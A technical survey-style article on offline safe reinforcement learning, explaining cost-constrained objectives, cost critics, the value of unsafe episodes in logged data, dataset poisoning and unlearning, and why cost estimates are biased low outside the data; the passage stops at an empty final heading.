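# Offline safe reinforcement learning from datasets that contain constraint violations

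## What it means to learn a safe policy from logged data

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a decision-making program from a fixed record of past behaviour, some of it unsafe, so that the program does its task well while keeping harm within a stated limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour according to the numerical reward it receives for each action. On a road or in a hospital, the errors are collisions and injured patients, so there is good reason to learn from records of past errors instead. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the Singapore Strait as an example. Ships there pass through narrow lanes in heavy traffic close to land, and a program learning by trial and error could run one aground, so it has to learn from historical data alone.

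### A driving log and its vocabulary

One example of logged data is the set of driving records in DSRL, a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) published in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The records come from MetaDrive, a self-driving simulator, and cover nine tasks with 1,000 drives each. The researchers varied how aggressively the simulated driver behaved, so the log mixes careful drives with reckless ones. A drive incurs cost when the car collides, leaves the road or goes too fast.

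Each row of the log records the *state* at one time step (261 numbers describing the situation), the *action* (two numbers, enough for steering and acceleration), the *reward*, the *cost* and the state that followed. Two flags mark whether the drive ended there or ran out of time. Reward measures progress on the task. Cost, recorded separately, is a non-negative number that signals a violation or its severity. An *episode* is one complete drive of at most 1,000 steps.

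A *policy*, written π(a | s), assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The policy that produced the log is called the *behaviour policy*, π_β, even if the log came from many drivers with different habits. Its formula is usually unknown, but if states recur in the log, one can estimate it by counting how often each action follows each state.

### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. A plain Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to another, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The constrained version adds a cost function and a cost limit l. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal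 like this:

maximise E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]  subject to  E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ l

The sums run over the steps t of an episode, and E is the average over all the randomness in the starting state, the traffic, and the policy's choices.

Maximising reward minus cost requires someone to decide in advance how much progress is worth a collision. Liu and colleagues observe that policies trained on this combined objective are often too risky or too timid. A limit on cost can at least be set in the units of the harm itself, such as the number of collisions.

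### Critics and the Bellman backup

A crash usually follows from a decision made some steps earlier, when the logged cost was still 0. A learning algorithm therefore needs to estimate what each action leads to. It does this with a *critic*, a learned function (nowadays a neural network) that takes a state and an action and predicts the discounted total of the rewards or costs that follow. Many offline safe methods train two critics, Q_r for reward and Q_c for cost.

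Both rest on the same piece of bookkeeping. The total from this step onwards equals this step's amount plus the discounted total from the next step onwards:

Q_r(s, a) = r + γ · E[ Q_r(s′, a′) ],  with a′ drawn from π(· | s′)

Q_c(s, a) = c + γ · E[ Q_c(s′, a′) ],  with a′ drawn from π(· | s′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action taken there. In each update, called a *Bellman backup*, the algorithm takes a row from the log, computes the right-hand side with its current critic, and moves the left-hand side towards the result. Suppose a car follows another too closely and holds its speed, at no immediate cost, and the critic currently estimates the future cost from the next state as 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the backup moves Q_c for holding speed towards 0 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. After many such updates, Q_c for a decision that led to a crash reflects the cost of that crash.

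The row supplies every input to the backup except a′, the action in the next state, which comes from the policy π under training. The log also contains the action the driver took in that state, but using it gives a SARSA-style estimate, which, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Q-Function Regularization* (2023) explains, approximates the Q-function of the behaviour policy. The cost limit applies to π, so checking it requires an estimate based on π's own actions. Suppose half the logged drivers braked at a wet bend and got through at no cost, while the other half did not brake and crashed at a cost of 1. Backups from logged actions would put the future cost of approaching the bend at about 0.5 (ignoring the discount), whatever π would do there. The true future cost is 0 for a policy that always brakes and 1 for a policy that never does.

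Evaluating only the behaviour policy can work well when there are no cost constraints. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that estimates the behaviour policy's Q-function, uses it to improve the policy once, and stops. On a large part of D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks, this beat the previously reported results of methods that alternate between evaluation and improvement. The paper attributes the weaker results of those methods to the high variance of evaluating one policy with another's data, which repeated optimisation magnifies. But D4RL has no explicit cost constraints. When only reward matters, a critic can misjudge the values of actions and still rank them correctly. Checking a cost constraint means comparing the estimated cost with the limit l, so the estimate itself has to be accurate. After the single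 improvement step, that estimate still describes the behaviour policy rather than the new policy that would be deployed.

Drawing a′ from the learned policy also has a drawback, because the log may not contain that action in s′. The backup then uses a guess for the action's value, which can introduce extrapolation error (discussed in a later section).

### A limit on the average and a ban on violations

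The limit in the constrained problem applies to an average over episodes. Xu and colleagues call this a soft constraint, unlike a hard constraint, which forbids a violation at any step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven formulations and find that most offline work constrains the average.

How much the choice matters shows up in three imaginary policies, each driving ten episodes under a cost limit of 10.

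| Policy | Cost of the ten episodes | Average at most 10? | Every episode at most 10? | No violation at any step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine at 0, one at 80 | yes (8) | no | no |
| B | all at 8 | yes (8) | yes | no |
| C | all at 0 | yes (0) | yes | yes |

Policy A satisfies the constraint but fails badly on one drive in ten, and its average cost is the same as B's. A cost of 80 for one drive is realistic, since the worst drive in six of the nine MetaDrive datasets has a cost of 85.

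One fix is to set l to zero. Cost is never negative, so if its average is zero, every episode with nonzero probability is free of violations, and the two kinds of constraint become equivalent. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) both define their problem this way, the latter with a binary cost. However, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that an approximate cost critic hardly ever outputs exactly zero, so requiring an estimated cost of zero rejects nearly every policy, including safe ones. There are also states from which no policy can avoid a violation, and there the problem has no solution. Using a small positive limit instead is also difficult, because most earlier methods cannot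 handle small limits, according to *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Wachi and colleagues expect formulations that require safety with probability one to give more safety but usually less reward.

Papers also differ in how they sum cost. Xu and colleagues discount future cost, as do Zheng and colleagues, while the DSRL benchmark and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) add up the raw costs of an episode. The two sums can differ greatly, so a published cost limit means little unless the reader knows which one it refers to. If a car incurs a cost of 1 at each of 50 consecutive steps, beginning at step 500, the plain sum is 50, five times a limit of 10, but the discounted sum with γ = 0.99 is about 0.26. Discounting helps train the critic because it keeps long totals finite and makes repeated backups converge to a single answer,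 but it also gives late harm very little weight. If cost were spread evenly over 1,000 steps, a plain limit of 10 would correspond to a discounted limit of about 1, though cost is rarely spread evenly.

A limit on the *probability* of any violation in an episode falls between a limit on average cost and an outright ban. Wachi and colleagues show that when each violating step has a cost of exactly 1, this probability never exceeds the expected number of violations. A limit of 0.05 on the expected undiscounted sum of costs therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation, while a limit of 10 gives no useful bound because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

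Discounting loosens the guarantee. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds this loosening and shows that it vanishes as γ approaches 1. For smaller γ, it gives a correction that in effect shrinks the limit until even a violation at the last step counts in full. For 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, this multiplies the limit by roughly 0.00004. The correction is exact, but a learned critic is unlikely to be accurate at that scale.

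### What "offline" secures

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline setting as one in which the dataset is complete before training begins and the policy acts in the environment only after training ends. A half-trained policy that would drive into a wall does no harm, because it is never run in the environment. For this reason, Wachi and colleagues count every offline algorithm as safe during training.

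Their survey marks safety after training separately, and far fewer methods have this mark. Of the five offline methods they list for the average limit, two have a theoretical guarantee that the finished policy is safe. One of these, by Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), assumes that whoever collected the data explored sufficiently, but Xu and colleagues object that this is seldom true of real logs.

Even a policy trained on ideal data can make many mistakes when deployed. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known result on imitation. Suppose that every state in the log comes with the correct action, and that the trained policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the log. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner could also visit new states with its own policy and get correct actions for those, the bound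 would grow only with Hε. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 100,000, these terms are 10 and 0.01. The bounds differ because one mistake can carry the car into a situation unlike anything in the log, where the low error rate no longer holds and further mistakes follow. These are worst-case bounds, and the policy may make far fewer mistakes on a road where errors are easy to correct, but a real log with collisions in it is much worse training data than the theorem assumes.

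Somebody must choose a learning algorithm's settings, and this step can undermine the promise of harmless training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose theirs by running candidate policies in the simulator, and they describe tuning without any interaction as an unsolved research problem. Tuning this way on a real road would bring back trial and error.

### Three aims that pull against each other

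Since a policy that strays far from the log relies on guesses, most methods add a further requirement. One of the simplest remedies in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is to hold the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. Xu and colleagues write the resulting problem as follows, before arguing against it:

maximise E[ Q_r(s, a) ]  subject to  E[ Q_c(s, a) ] ≤ l  and  D(π, π_β) ≤ ξ

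D is a divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and ξ is the tolerance. The averages are taken over states from the log and actions from π. This differs slightly from the original problem, where episodes begin at a starting state. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still gives essentially this form as the usual statement of the problem.

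Reward and cost conflict in the logged data. Driving faster earns more reward, and when Liu and colleagues plotted each logged drive's total reward against its total cost, the highest reward at a given cost rose as cost increased in most of the MetaDrive datasets.

The cost limit can also conflict with the requirement to stay close to the behaviour policy. Suppose drivers in the log overtake half the time at a certain spot, with an expected later cost of 40 if they overtake and 0 if they hang back. Copying them gives an expected cost of 20. To meet a limit of 10, the new policy may overtake at most a quarter of the time. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice for D, that policy is about 0.13 away from the behaviour policy. With a tolerance of 0.05, the policy can reduce overtaking only to about 34%, for an expected cost of nearly 14, so no policy satisfies both constraints.

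The closeness rule does not help in this example, because the log has enough data on both actions to support the estimates for each. Matching the proportions in the log is stricter than staying among the actions it covers. If only one driver in a thousand had hung back, the rule would guard against a real risk of error, because the low cost estimated for hanging back would be based on a handful of rows. A divergence limit restrains the policy in both cases, even though the evidence is thin only in the second.

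Removing the unsafe drives before training would reconcile the two constraints, since the remaining drivers all respect the limit and copying them is safe. Xu and colleagues reject this approach because it would also remove the high-reward stretches of driving.

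## What unsafe episodes add to a dataset

Xu and colleagues' objection to deleting unsafe drives applies to any episode that goes wrong only partway through. A small example shows roughly how much reward could be lost.

### Two episodes with a state in common

Suppose the cost limit l is 5 and the log contains two episodes. They start in the same state and are also in the same state halfway through.

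| Episode | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | reward 6, cost 0 | reward 6, cost 8 | reward 12, cost 8 |
| B | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 5, cost 0 |

Episode A breaks the limit. Deleting it leaves B, with a reward of 5, as the best behaviour in the log. But a policy could follow A to the middle state and then follow B, for a reward of 9 and a constraint cost of 0. Combining good parts of different episodes like this is called *stitching*.

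Bellman backups can join A's first half to B's second half. If each half is treated as a single action and the discount is ignored, the reward critic learns 6 for A's action in the middle state and 3 for B's, while the cost critic learns 8 and 0. A policy that must keep every episode's cost under 5 picks B's action there. When the algorithm backs up A's opening with that choice, it gets a reward of 6 + 3 = 9 at a cost of 0, which is better than the reward of 5 for B's opening. A's high-cost second half is also useful because it is the cost critic's only evidence that A's action in the middle state leads to harm.

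If the limit applies only to the average cost, the policy can earn an even higher reward. When it takes A's second half in five out of eight episodes, its average cost is exactly 5 and its average reward is about 10.9, although each of those five episodes exceeds the limit.

The example makes stitching easier by having the two episodes share an exact state. Exact repeats are rare in a log like MetaDrive's, where a state consists of 261 numbers. Stitching there depends on the critic giving similar values to similar states, and if it treats different states as similar, the joined path may not exist.

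### Logs with no violations in them

Removing all unsafe data also leaves the cost critic with no examples of cost to learn from. If every row has a cost of 0, a critic that outputs 0 for all states and actions satisfies every backup, since 0 + γ × 0 = 0.

Some logs never contained violations, because people try not to crash expensive machines. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* gives the example of an operator who stops a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state has a cost of 0, but without the operator, the robot's inertia would have carried it into the obstacle whatever it did next. Such a state is *infeasible*, meaning that no policy can avoid a violation from there. (A later section explains how to compute feasibility.) Because the log records the approach but no collision, training on it does not penalize a policy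 for failing to slow down.

The paper's method, PROCO, makes up for the missing violations with a written description of the danger and a learned simulator. A language model first turns the description into a short program that takes a state and returns 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. The researchers prompt the model to be somewhat cautious, so that the program also flags states close to a violation. To pass a check against data, the program must flag all of 100 real unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If the program fails, the language model receives the percentages and tries again, up to ten times.

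In one task, a robot has to push a box without coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The first program used exactly that distance and flagged 2% of the safe samples. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, and the third used 0.45. In a walking task with a speed limit, a program with a 5% safety margin missed two of the 100 real violations. The log records the robot's speed only at the end of each time step, and the robot may have gone faster during the step. The language model had to widen the margin twice, to 15%. Safe data alone would not have revealed this problem, so a few violations help even a method designed for logs without them.

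PROCO then trains five *dynamics models*, each of which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The models predict the result of one slightly randomised policy action from a logged state. PROCO runs the cost program on each prediction and counts the step as a violation if the program flags any of them. It uses the simulated steps that end in a violation in estimating which states are feasible, and discards the rest. It still trains the reward critic and the policy on logged data only.

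The researchers tested PROCO on 17 simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard test suite. They removed the unsafe data from the DSRL logs but kept the data leading up to violations. They report *normalised cost*, which is an episode's measured cost divided by a limit (here 10), so values above 1 are violations. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the worst return in the log and 1 is the best.

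On these logs, FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, had an average cost of 10.70 and was safe on none of the 17 tasks. Behaviour cloning, which copies logged actions, had an average cost of 4.44 and was also safe on none, even though none of the rows it copied was unsafe. Adding PROCO to FISOR lowered its average cost to 0.60 and made it safe on 15 tasks. PROCO also lowered the average cost of two other recent methods, CAPS from 4.96 to 0.69 and LSPC from 6.99 to 1.44.

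FISOR's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so the safer policies completed little of the task. They also fell short of the paper's goal of eliminating violations, since a normalised cost of 0.60 still amounts to 6 units of cost per episode.

PROCO depends on the accuracy of its dynamics model. Simulating five steps ahead instead of one raised the average cost from 0.60 to 4.41, because prediction errors accumulate with each step. The increase came from the navigation tasks, where movement is hard to predict. Longer simulations did not cause a similar increase in the velocity tasks, where the models are more accurate. The cautious cost program helps keep simulations short by widening the unsafe zone, so that one step is often enough to reach it. The program can only use variables in the recorded state, so PROCO does not apply when the relevant variable is missing. It also does not yet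 work with camera images.

### How many violations are enough

In the same paper, the researchers removed the unsafe data and then put back 10%, 20%, 50% and finally all of it. With 10%, FISOR on its own still had an average cost of about 7 in each of three random selections, against about 0.75 with PROCO. Leaving PROCO out became a reasonable choice only with all the unsafe data, when it gave up some safety for more reward. This is good evidence against discarding violations, at least for a method that has to learn from them what is dangerous.

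However, PROCO's own cost rose moderately as unsafe data was added back. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the policy partly imitates the logged data and so picks up some unsafe actions.

The best argument for deleting unsafe episodes is that a policy trained by imitation should not copy them, even though a cost critic needs violations. For a method that relies entirely on imitation, keeping only the safe episodes is an obvious precaution, and the DSRL benchmark (covered later) includes that approach among its baselines. A method with separate critics can instead train its cost estimates on all the data and limit what the policy imitates. PROCO similarly uses its simulated data to train the cost critic but not the reward critic or the policy. When the researchers trained all three on that data, cost stayed about the same but average reward fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

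### Generating the episodes that are missing

Deleting unsafe episodes helps little if few safe ones would remain. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) call a dataset *tempting* if the policy that produced it earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit, which is possible only by breaking the limit. A *conservative* dataset comes from a policy with less reward and less cost than that best policy. Methods that stay close to the data learn to break the limit from tempting data and to earn too little reward from conservative data. BCQ-Lag, one such method, chooses among actions similar to the logged ones and puts an adjustable weight on cost. When Yao and colleagues trained it on tempting data for six simulated tasks, its normalised cost was between 1.96 and 5.19.

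The first method tried was reweighting, which samples rows with high reward and low cost more often. It worked when the dataset covered the full range of behaviour but failed on tempting data, because the necessary episodes were missing and reweighting cannot add them.

OASIS therefore generates new data with a diffusion model. During training, the algorithm adds noise to short stretches of logged states, and the model learns to remove it, given the total reward and cost of each stretch. To generate data, OASIS takes a real logged state, fills the steps after it with noise, and has the model remove the noise, given a high target reward and a target cost that suits the limit. A second model infers which action would lead from each generated state to the next, and two more fill in the reward and cost. BCQ-Lag then trains a policy on the generated data.

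In the example above, one would give the model the shared opening state and request high reward at zero cost. Ideally, the model would return A's first half followed by B's second half. The stitching would then happen in the data, before any critic is trained on it.

On the same six tasks, with a cost limit of 20, OASIS was the only method to stay within the limit on all six, with normalised costs from 0.02 to 0.89. FISOR stayed within it on five, usually with less reward than OASIS. On the task where a simulated car drives in a circle, for instance, FISOR earned a reward of 0.24 and OASIS 0.76. On one task, generated data less than 2% the size of the original log was enough to train a good policy.

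Training on generated data does not ensure that a policy stays within the cost limit. The researchers also trained BCQ-Lag on data from a conditional variational autoencoder, a different type of generative model, and it broke the limit on five tasks. The autoencoder produced nearly the same data whatever levels of reward and cost they specified.

Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can exceed the limit:

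V_c − l ≤ (2 · C_max / (1 − γ)) × (combined error)

V_c is the policy's expected discounted cost, and C_max is the largest cost a single step can have. The combined error covers the diffusion model, the inferred actions and the policy's distance from the generated data. With C_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so a combined error of 0.05 allows the policy to exceed the limit by 10. The proof also assumes that, for some choice of target reward and cost, the generated states closely resemble those of the best safe policy, which nobody can check from the log. The measured costs are much better evidence than the bound, though they come from only three training runs per task, and on three tasks the spread between runs extended past the limit. The paper acknowledges that zero violations are still hard to achieve with the method.

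### Unsafe episodes as negative examples

In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024) keep the unsafe episodes and train the policy, without a critic, to avoid them. They sort whole episodes into two sets. The desirable set contains the safe episodes with the highest rewards. The undesirable set contains every episode over the cost limit, plus the safe episodes with the lowest rewards.

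The method compares the policy with a reference policy π_ref, which imitates the whole log, and gives each episode a score:

ψ = Σ γ^t · α · log[ π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ]

Here α is a scaling constant. The score is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference to take the actions in the episode, and negative if it is less likely. A sigmoid converts the score into the predicted probability that the episode is desirable. With α = 1 and no discount, a three-step episode gets 8/9 if each action is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference, and 1/9 if each is half as likely. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions match the two sets.

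The sigmoid reduces an episode's effect on training once the episode is clearly classified correctly. Gong and colleagues reject the simpler approach of directly raising the probability of desirable actions and lowering that of undesirable ones, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound and training could keep lowering an undesirable action's probability forever.

The weakness of this approach is that it classifies each episode as a whole. In the stitching example, A exceeds the limit and goes into the undesirable set, so training makes all of A's actions less likely, including the harmless, high-reward first half. With only these two episodes, the policy would imitate B for a reward of 5, no better than if A had been deleted. All unsafe episodes also get the same weight, so one with a cost of 6 counts as much as one with a cost of 80. Changing the limit requires retraining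 because it can change which episodes are undesirable. With l = 10, for example, A would be the best episode in the log.

This may matter less in a large log, because safe episodes can contain openings like A's. Gong and colleagues report high rewards within the cost limit on most of 38 DSRL tasks, and better results than competing methods.

### Violations recorded as safe

An unsafe episode is useful only if the log records its cost. If the cost is missing, a critic learns to rate the dangerous behaviour as safe, and if the reward is high, the policy will favour it. A broken sensor or an attacker could cause the cost to go unrecorded.

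In *Safe-RULE*, Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026) poisoned datasets deliberately. They trained adversarial policies to produce episodes with high cost, high reward or low reward, set every recorded cost in those episodes to zero, and mixed them into clean data as 5% or 15% of the total. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, BEAR-Lag, another method that stays close to the data, had a cost of 208 after training on data with 5% high-cost poison.

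If the data's owner knows which episodes are poisoned, the most straightforward solution is to delete them and retrain. Safe-RULE tries to avoid retraining by making the existing policy and critics unlearn the poisoned data. On clean data, the critics continue with ordinary Bellman backups. On poisoned data, training pushes the estimated cost above the limit (to 10.5 in the experiments) and the estimated reward down to a level typical of clean data. The push weakens once the estimates pass these levels.

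The policy update is harder to justify. On clean data, it maximises reward within the cost limit. In the poisoned states, one term of the formula favours actions whose estimated cost is above the limit. Jiang and colleagues explain that this moves the policy away from the poisoned behaviour, but the critics have just learned to give that behaviour a high cost, which is what the term favours. If the deployed robot reaches one of these states, it needs a safe action, and this term works against choosing one.

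Unlearning nevertheless helped a great deal in the experiments, reducing BEAR-Lag's cost from 208 to 8.9, for example. With the method CPQ, unlearning took 5 to 10 minutes depending on the task, while retraining took two to five hours. But of the 96 combinations of method, task, attack and amount of poison, 31 still had a cost above 10 after unlearning, and 28 of those involved BCQ-Lag or a method called COptiDICE. A few hours of retraining seems worthwhile to avoid these high costs, so the case for unlearning is stronger for systems that take much longer to train.

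This type of unlearning is *approximate*. *UBA-ORL* (2026) explains that exact unlearning must give the same result as retraining without the data, while approximate unlearning is only meant to come close. The paper adds that the procedure can itself create security risks.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot counter poisoned data that nobody has identified. Where the recorded states reveal the violation, a cost program like PROCO's might find some of this data by flagging rows that have a cost of 0 but show the robot inside a hazard. Correcting the cost in those rows would let them show where the hazards are again, whereas deleting them would lose that information.

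## Why cost estimates go wrong outside the data

Even a log that records every cost correctly covers only what the behaviour policy did. An algorithm must use that log to estimate a new policy's cost before anyone deploys it. This is called *off-policy evaluation*, and its two standard approaches fail in different ways.

### Estimating the cost of an untried policy

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced *fitted Q evaluation*, which repeats the Bellman backup over the whole log while the new policy stays fixed. It starts from an arbitrary critic Q_0. In round k, it computes a target for every row i,

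y_i = c_i + γ · Q_{k−1}(s′_i, π(s′_i))

and fits the next critic, Q_k, to these targets by ordinary regression. Each round multiplies the influence of the arbitrary start by γ, so with γ = 0.99 less than 1% of it is left after 500 rounds. The estimated cost of the policy is the last critic's average output over starting states.

*Importance weighting* needs no critic. It multiplies the cost of each logged episode by a weight and averages the results. The weight is the probability of the episode's actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy:

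w = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / π_β(a_t | s_t)

In the wet bend example from the first section, half the drivers braked and the other half crashed at a cost of 1. For a policy that always brakes, importance sampling gives the drives with braking a weight of 2 and the crashes a weight of 0, so it correctly estimates the cost as 0. Fitted Q evaluation gives the same answer.

Importance weighting is unbiased, but Le and colleagues note that its variance is often high. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the careful action with probability 10/11 at every step, and the new policy always takes it. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the behaviour policy's is 1.1 for each careful action and 0 for any other. Over 100 steps, an entirely careful episode gets a weight of 1.1^100, or about 13,800, while all other episodes get 0. Only about one logged episode in 13,800 is entirely careful. If the new policy's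 true cost is 8 in every episode, a log of 1,000 episodes will give an estimate of 0 about 93% of the time and an estimate of 110 or more otherwise. The estimates average 8 over many logs, but with only one log, the policy will most likely look perfectly safe. Over 1,000 steps, the weight would have 42 digits. The method also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are usually unknown.

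A single ratio for each row can replace the long product. Let d^π(s, a) be the discounted frequency with which the new policy would visit a state and take an action there, and d^D(s, a) the frequency of that pair in the log. The estimated cost per step is then the average of c · d^π / d^D over the logged rows. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) builds an offline constrained method on this ratio. It learns the ratio from the balance condition that the visits to each state must equal the visits that begin there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere.

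Later work changed the training procedure to get higher rewards, but the resulting solutions no longer satisfied the balance condition. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) proves that one such procedure learns only π(a | s) / π_β(a | s), the ratio of action probabilities within a state. Suppose half the logged drives turn onto a side road, where a hazard later adds a cost of 12, and the new policy always turns. Only one action is possible at the hazard, so the action ratio there is 1. The estimate therefore keeps the logged frequency of 0.5 and gives a cost of 12 × 0.5 = 6. But the new policy reaches the hazard on every drive, so its true cost is 12. If the limit is 10, this unsafe policy appears safe. The paper reports that a constrained method with this flaw completely failed to satisfy the cost limit, and it corrects the flaw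 with a further optimisation that recovers the missing ratio of state frequencies.

### Extrapolation error

Fitted Q evaluation is least reliable when it estimates the value of the policy's action in the next state. If the log has no similar action in a similar state, the regression has no data to fit there, and the critic's output is close to arbitrary. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

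Missing data is the most obvious cause of bad cost estimates, but estimates can also be wrong where data exist. If a car skidded on one of three logged passes over an icy patch, the skidding probability estimated from the log is one third, whatever the real probability is. The regression also puts the most weight on whatever is common in the log. A critic can therefore fit the log well overall and still be poor exactly where the new policy acts.

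Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents at the same time on identical data, using the same learning algorithm, DDPG, but only one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. In another test, an agent trained on a million steps of expert behaviour soon began choosing unfamiliar actions over the expert's because its critic overestimated their value.

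Those experiments concern reward, where the dangerous error is an overestimate. An online agent would try the overrated action, get less reward than predicted, and correct its critic. An offline agent cannot try the action during training, so the error remains. For cost, the dangerous error is an underestimate, which also goes uncorrected offline.

### How optimisation finds the underestimates

Even if the cost estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the errors don't cancel out, because the policy uses the estimates to choose actions.

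Suppose ten actions are available in a state, each with a true cost of 12, and the limit is 10, so all ten are unsafe. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 7.4 on average, and in about 95% of cases at least one action will appear safe. Searching over more actions makes the underestimate worse, and with a hundred such actions the lowest estimate averages about 4.5.

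This can happen even if the policy doesn't minimise cost. Suppose it picks the most rewarding action among those whose estimated cost is within the limit, and reward is unrelated to the critic's errors. The estimate for the chosen action then averages about 8.2, because an action with a true cost of 12 can pass only if the critic underestimates it by at least 2.

This selection also favours unfamiliar actions. Suppose the log covers nine of the ten actions well, so their cost estimates have an error of 0.5, while the tenth is rare and its estimate has an error of 6. The estimate for each well-covered action has about 3 chances in 100,000 of falling below the limit, compared with a 37% chance for the rare one. Almost every action that wrongly passes will therefore be one the log has little information about.

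Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the general rule as an inequality. If ε is noise with an average of zero, then

E[ min_a ( Q_c(s, a) + ε_a ) ] ≤ min_a Q_c(s, a)

So the minimum of noisy estimates is biased low even if each estimate is unbiased. Backups then pass the bias on to earlier states. Suppose every backup comes out 0.05 too low. After one backup the error is −0.05, and after two it is −0.05 − 0.99 × 0.05 = −0.0995. It eventually settles at

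−0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = −5

and a true cost of 12 becomes an estimate of 7. The calculation assumes the same bias at every state along the way, which is a simplification. But an error of 0.05 in a single backup is small enough to go unnoticed in training, where it adds only 0.0025 to the squared error.

### What makes cost harder than reward

A cost estimate is compared with a limit, so even a small error can reverse a decision when the true cost is close to that limit. If the limit is 10, a policy with a true cost of 10.5 and an estimate of 9.5 is deployed and breaks the limit, while one with a true cost of 9.5 and an estimate of 10.5 is rejected even though it meets the limit. Training can make the error larger. Many methods put a Lagrange multiplier on cost, and Wu and colleagues point out that its ideal value is 0 if the estimated cost is below the limit and infinite if it is above. An estimate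 on the wrong side of the limit therefore pushes the multiplier in the wrong direction.

Overestimating and underestimating cost also do different kinds of harm. *C-MCTS* (2023), a planning method that uses a cost critic to rule out branches of a search tree, loses some reward when the critic overestimates cost, because it discards safe branches. When the critic underestimates cost, the planner follows an unsafe branch in a simulator, and the resulting violation becomes training data that corrects the critic. When a policy is trained from a fixed log, the violation that reveals the underestimate happens after deployment.

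Violations are also rare in most logs. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* that most logged state-action pairs have a cost of zero, so a critic trained on them predicts very low cost for most familiar behaviour. Some of that behaviour may be risky but happened not to cause a violation in the log. If a manoeuvre causes a crash 5% of the time and appears 20 times in the log, there is a 36% chance that none of those attempts ended in a crash, which would make it indistinguishable from a harmless manoeuvre in the data. Out of ten such manoeuvres, three or four on average would look free of risk, and a policy trained to keep cost low would prefer those.

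To avoid overrating actions, many ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms train two reward critics and use the lower of the two estimates. Doing the same for cost is dangerous because it makes unsafe actions more likely to look safe, so the cautious choice for cost is the higher estimate. Xu and colleagues use the lower estimate for reward but deliberately not for cost. The table shows the effect for the earlier example of ten unsafe actions with a true cost of 12, under a limit of 10 and with errors of standard deviation 3. Using the higher estimate also rejects more safe actions, and the last column gives the chance of rejecting one whose true cost is 8.

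| Estimate used | At least one of ten unsafe actions passes | A safe action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lower of two critics | 99.7% | 6% |
| One critic | 95% | 25% |
| Higher of two critics | 48% | 44% |
| Highest of five critics | 1% | 77% |

Using the highest estimate from five critics removes nearly all the danger, but it also rules out about three quarters of the safe actions. Wu and colleagues use a more adjustable rule: they train several cost critics that differ only in their initial weights, then take the average estimate plus k times the standard deviation between critics. This adds more caution where the critics disagree more. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) applies a similar upper estimate to offline data and acknowledges that it narrows the set of policies that count as safe.

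The table assumes that the critics' errors are independent, which is optimistic for critics trained on the same log. If a manoeuvre happened to cause no crashes in 20 logged attempts, all five critics learn that it is safe and their disagreement is close to zero. Disagreement can therefore reveal where the critics' estimates differ, but not an error they all learned from the data. Some offline methods instead raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions directly, as the next section describes.

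The method in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) stores unsafe states in a memory and adds an extra cost only to states that resemble them. A log that contains violations could supply this memory from the start. However, the method sets the size of the extra cost by comparing its critic's estimates with the costs of fresh episodes from the current policy, which an offline learner cannot collect.

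### Measured errors

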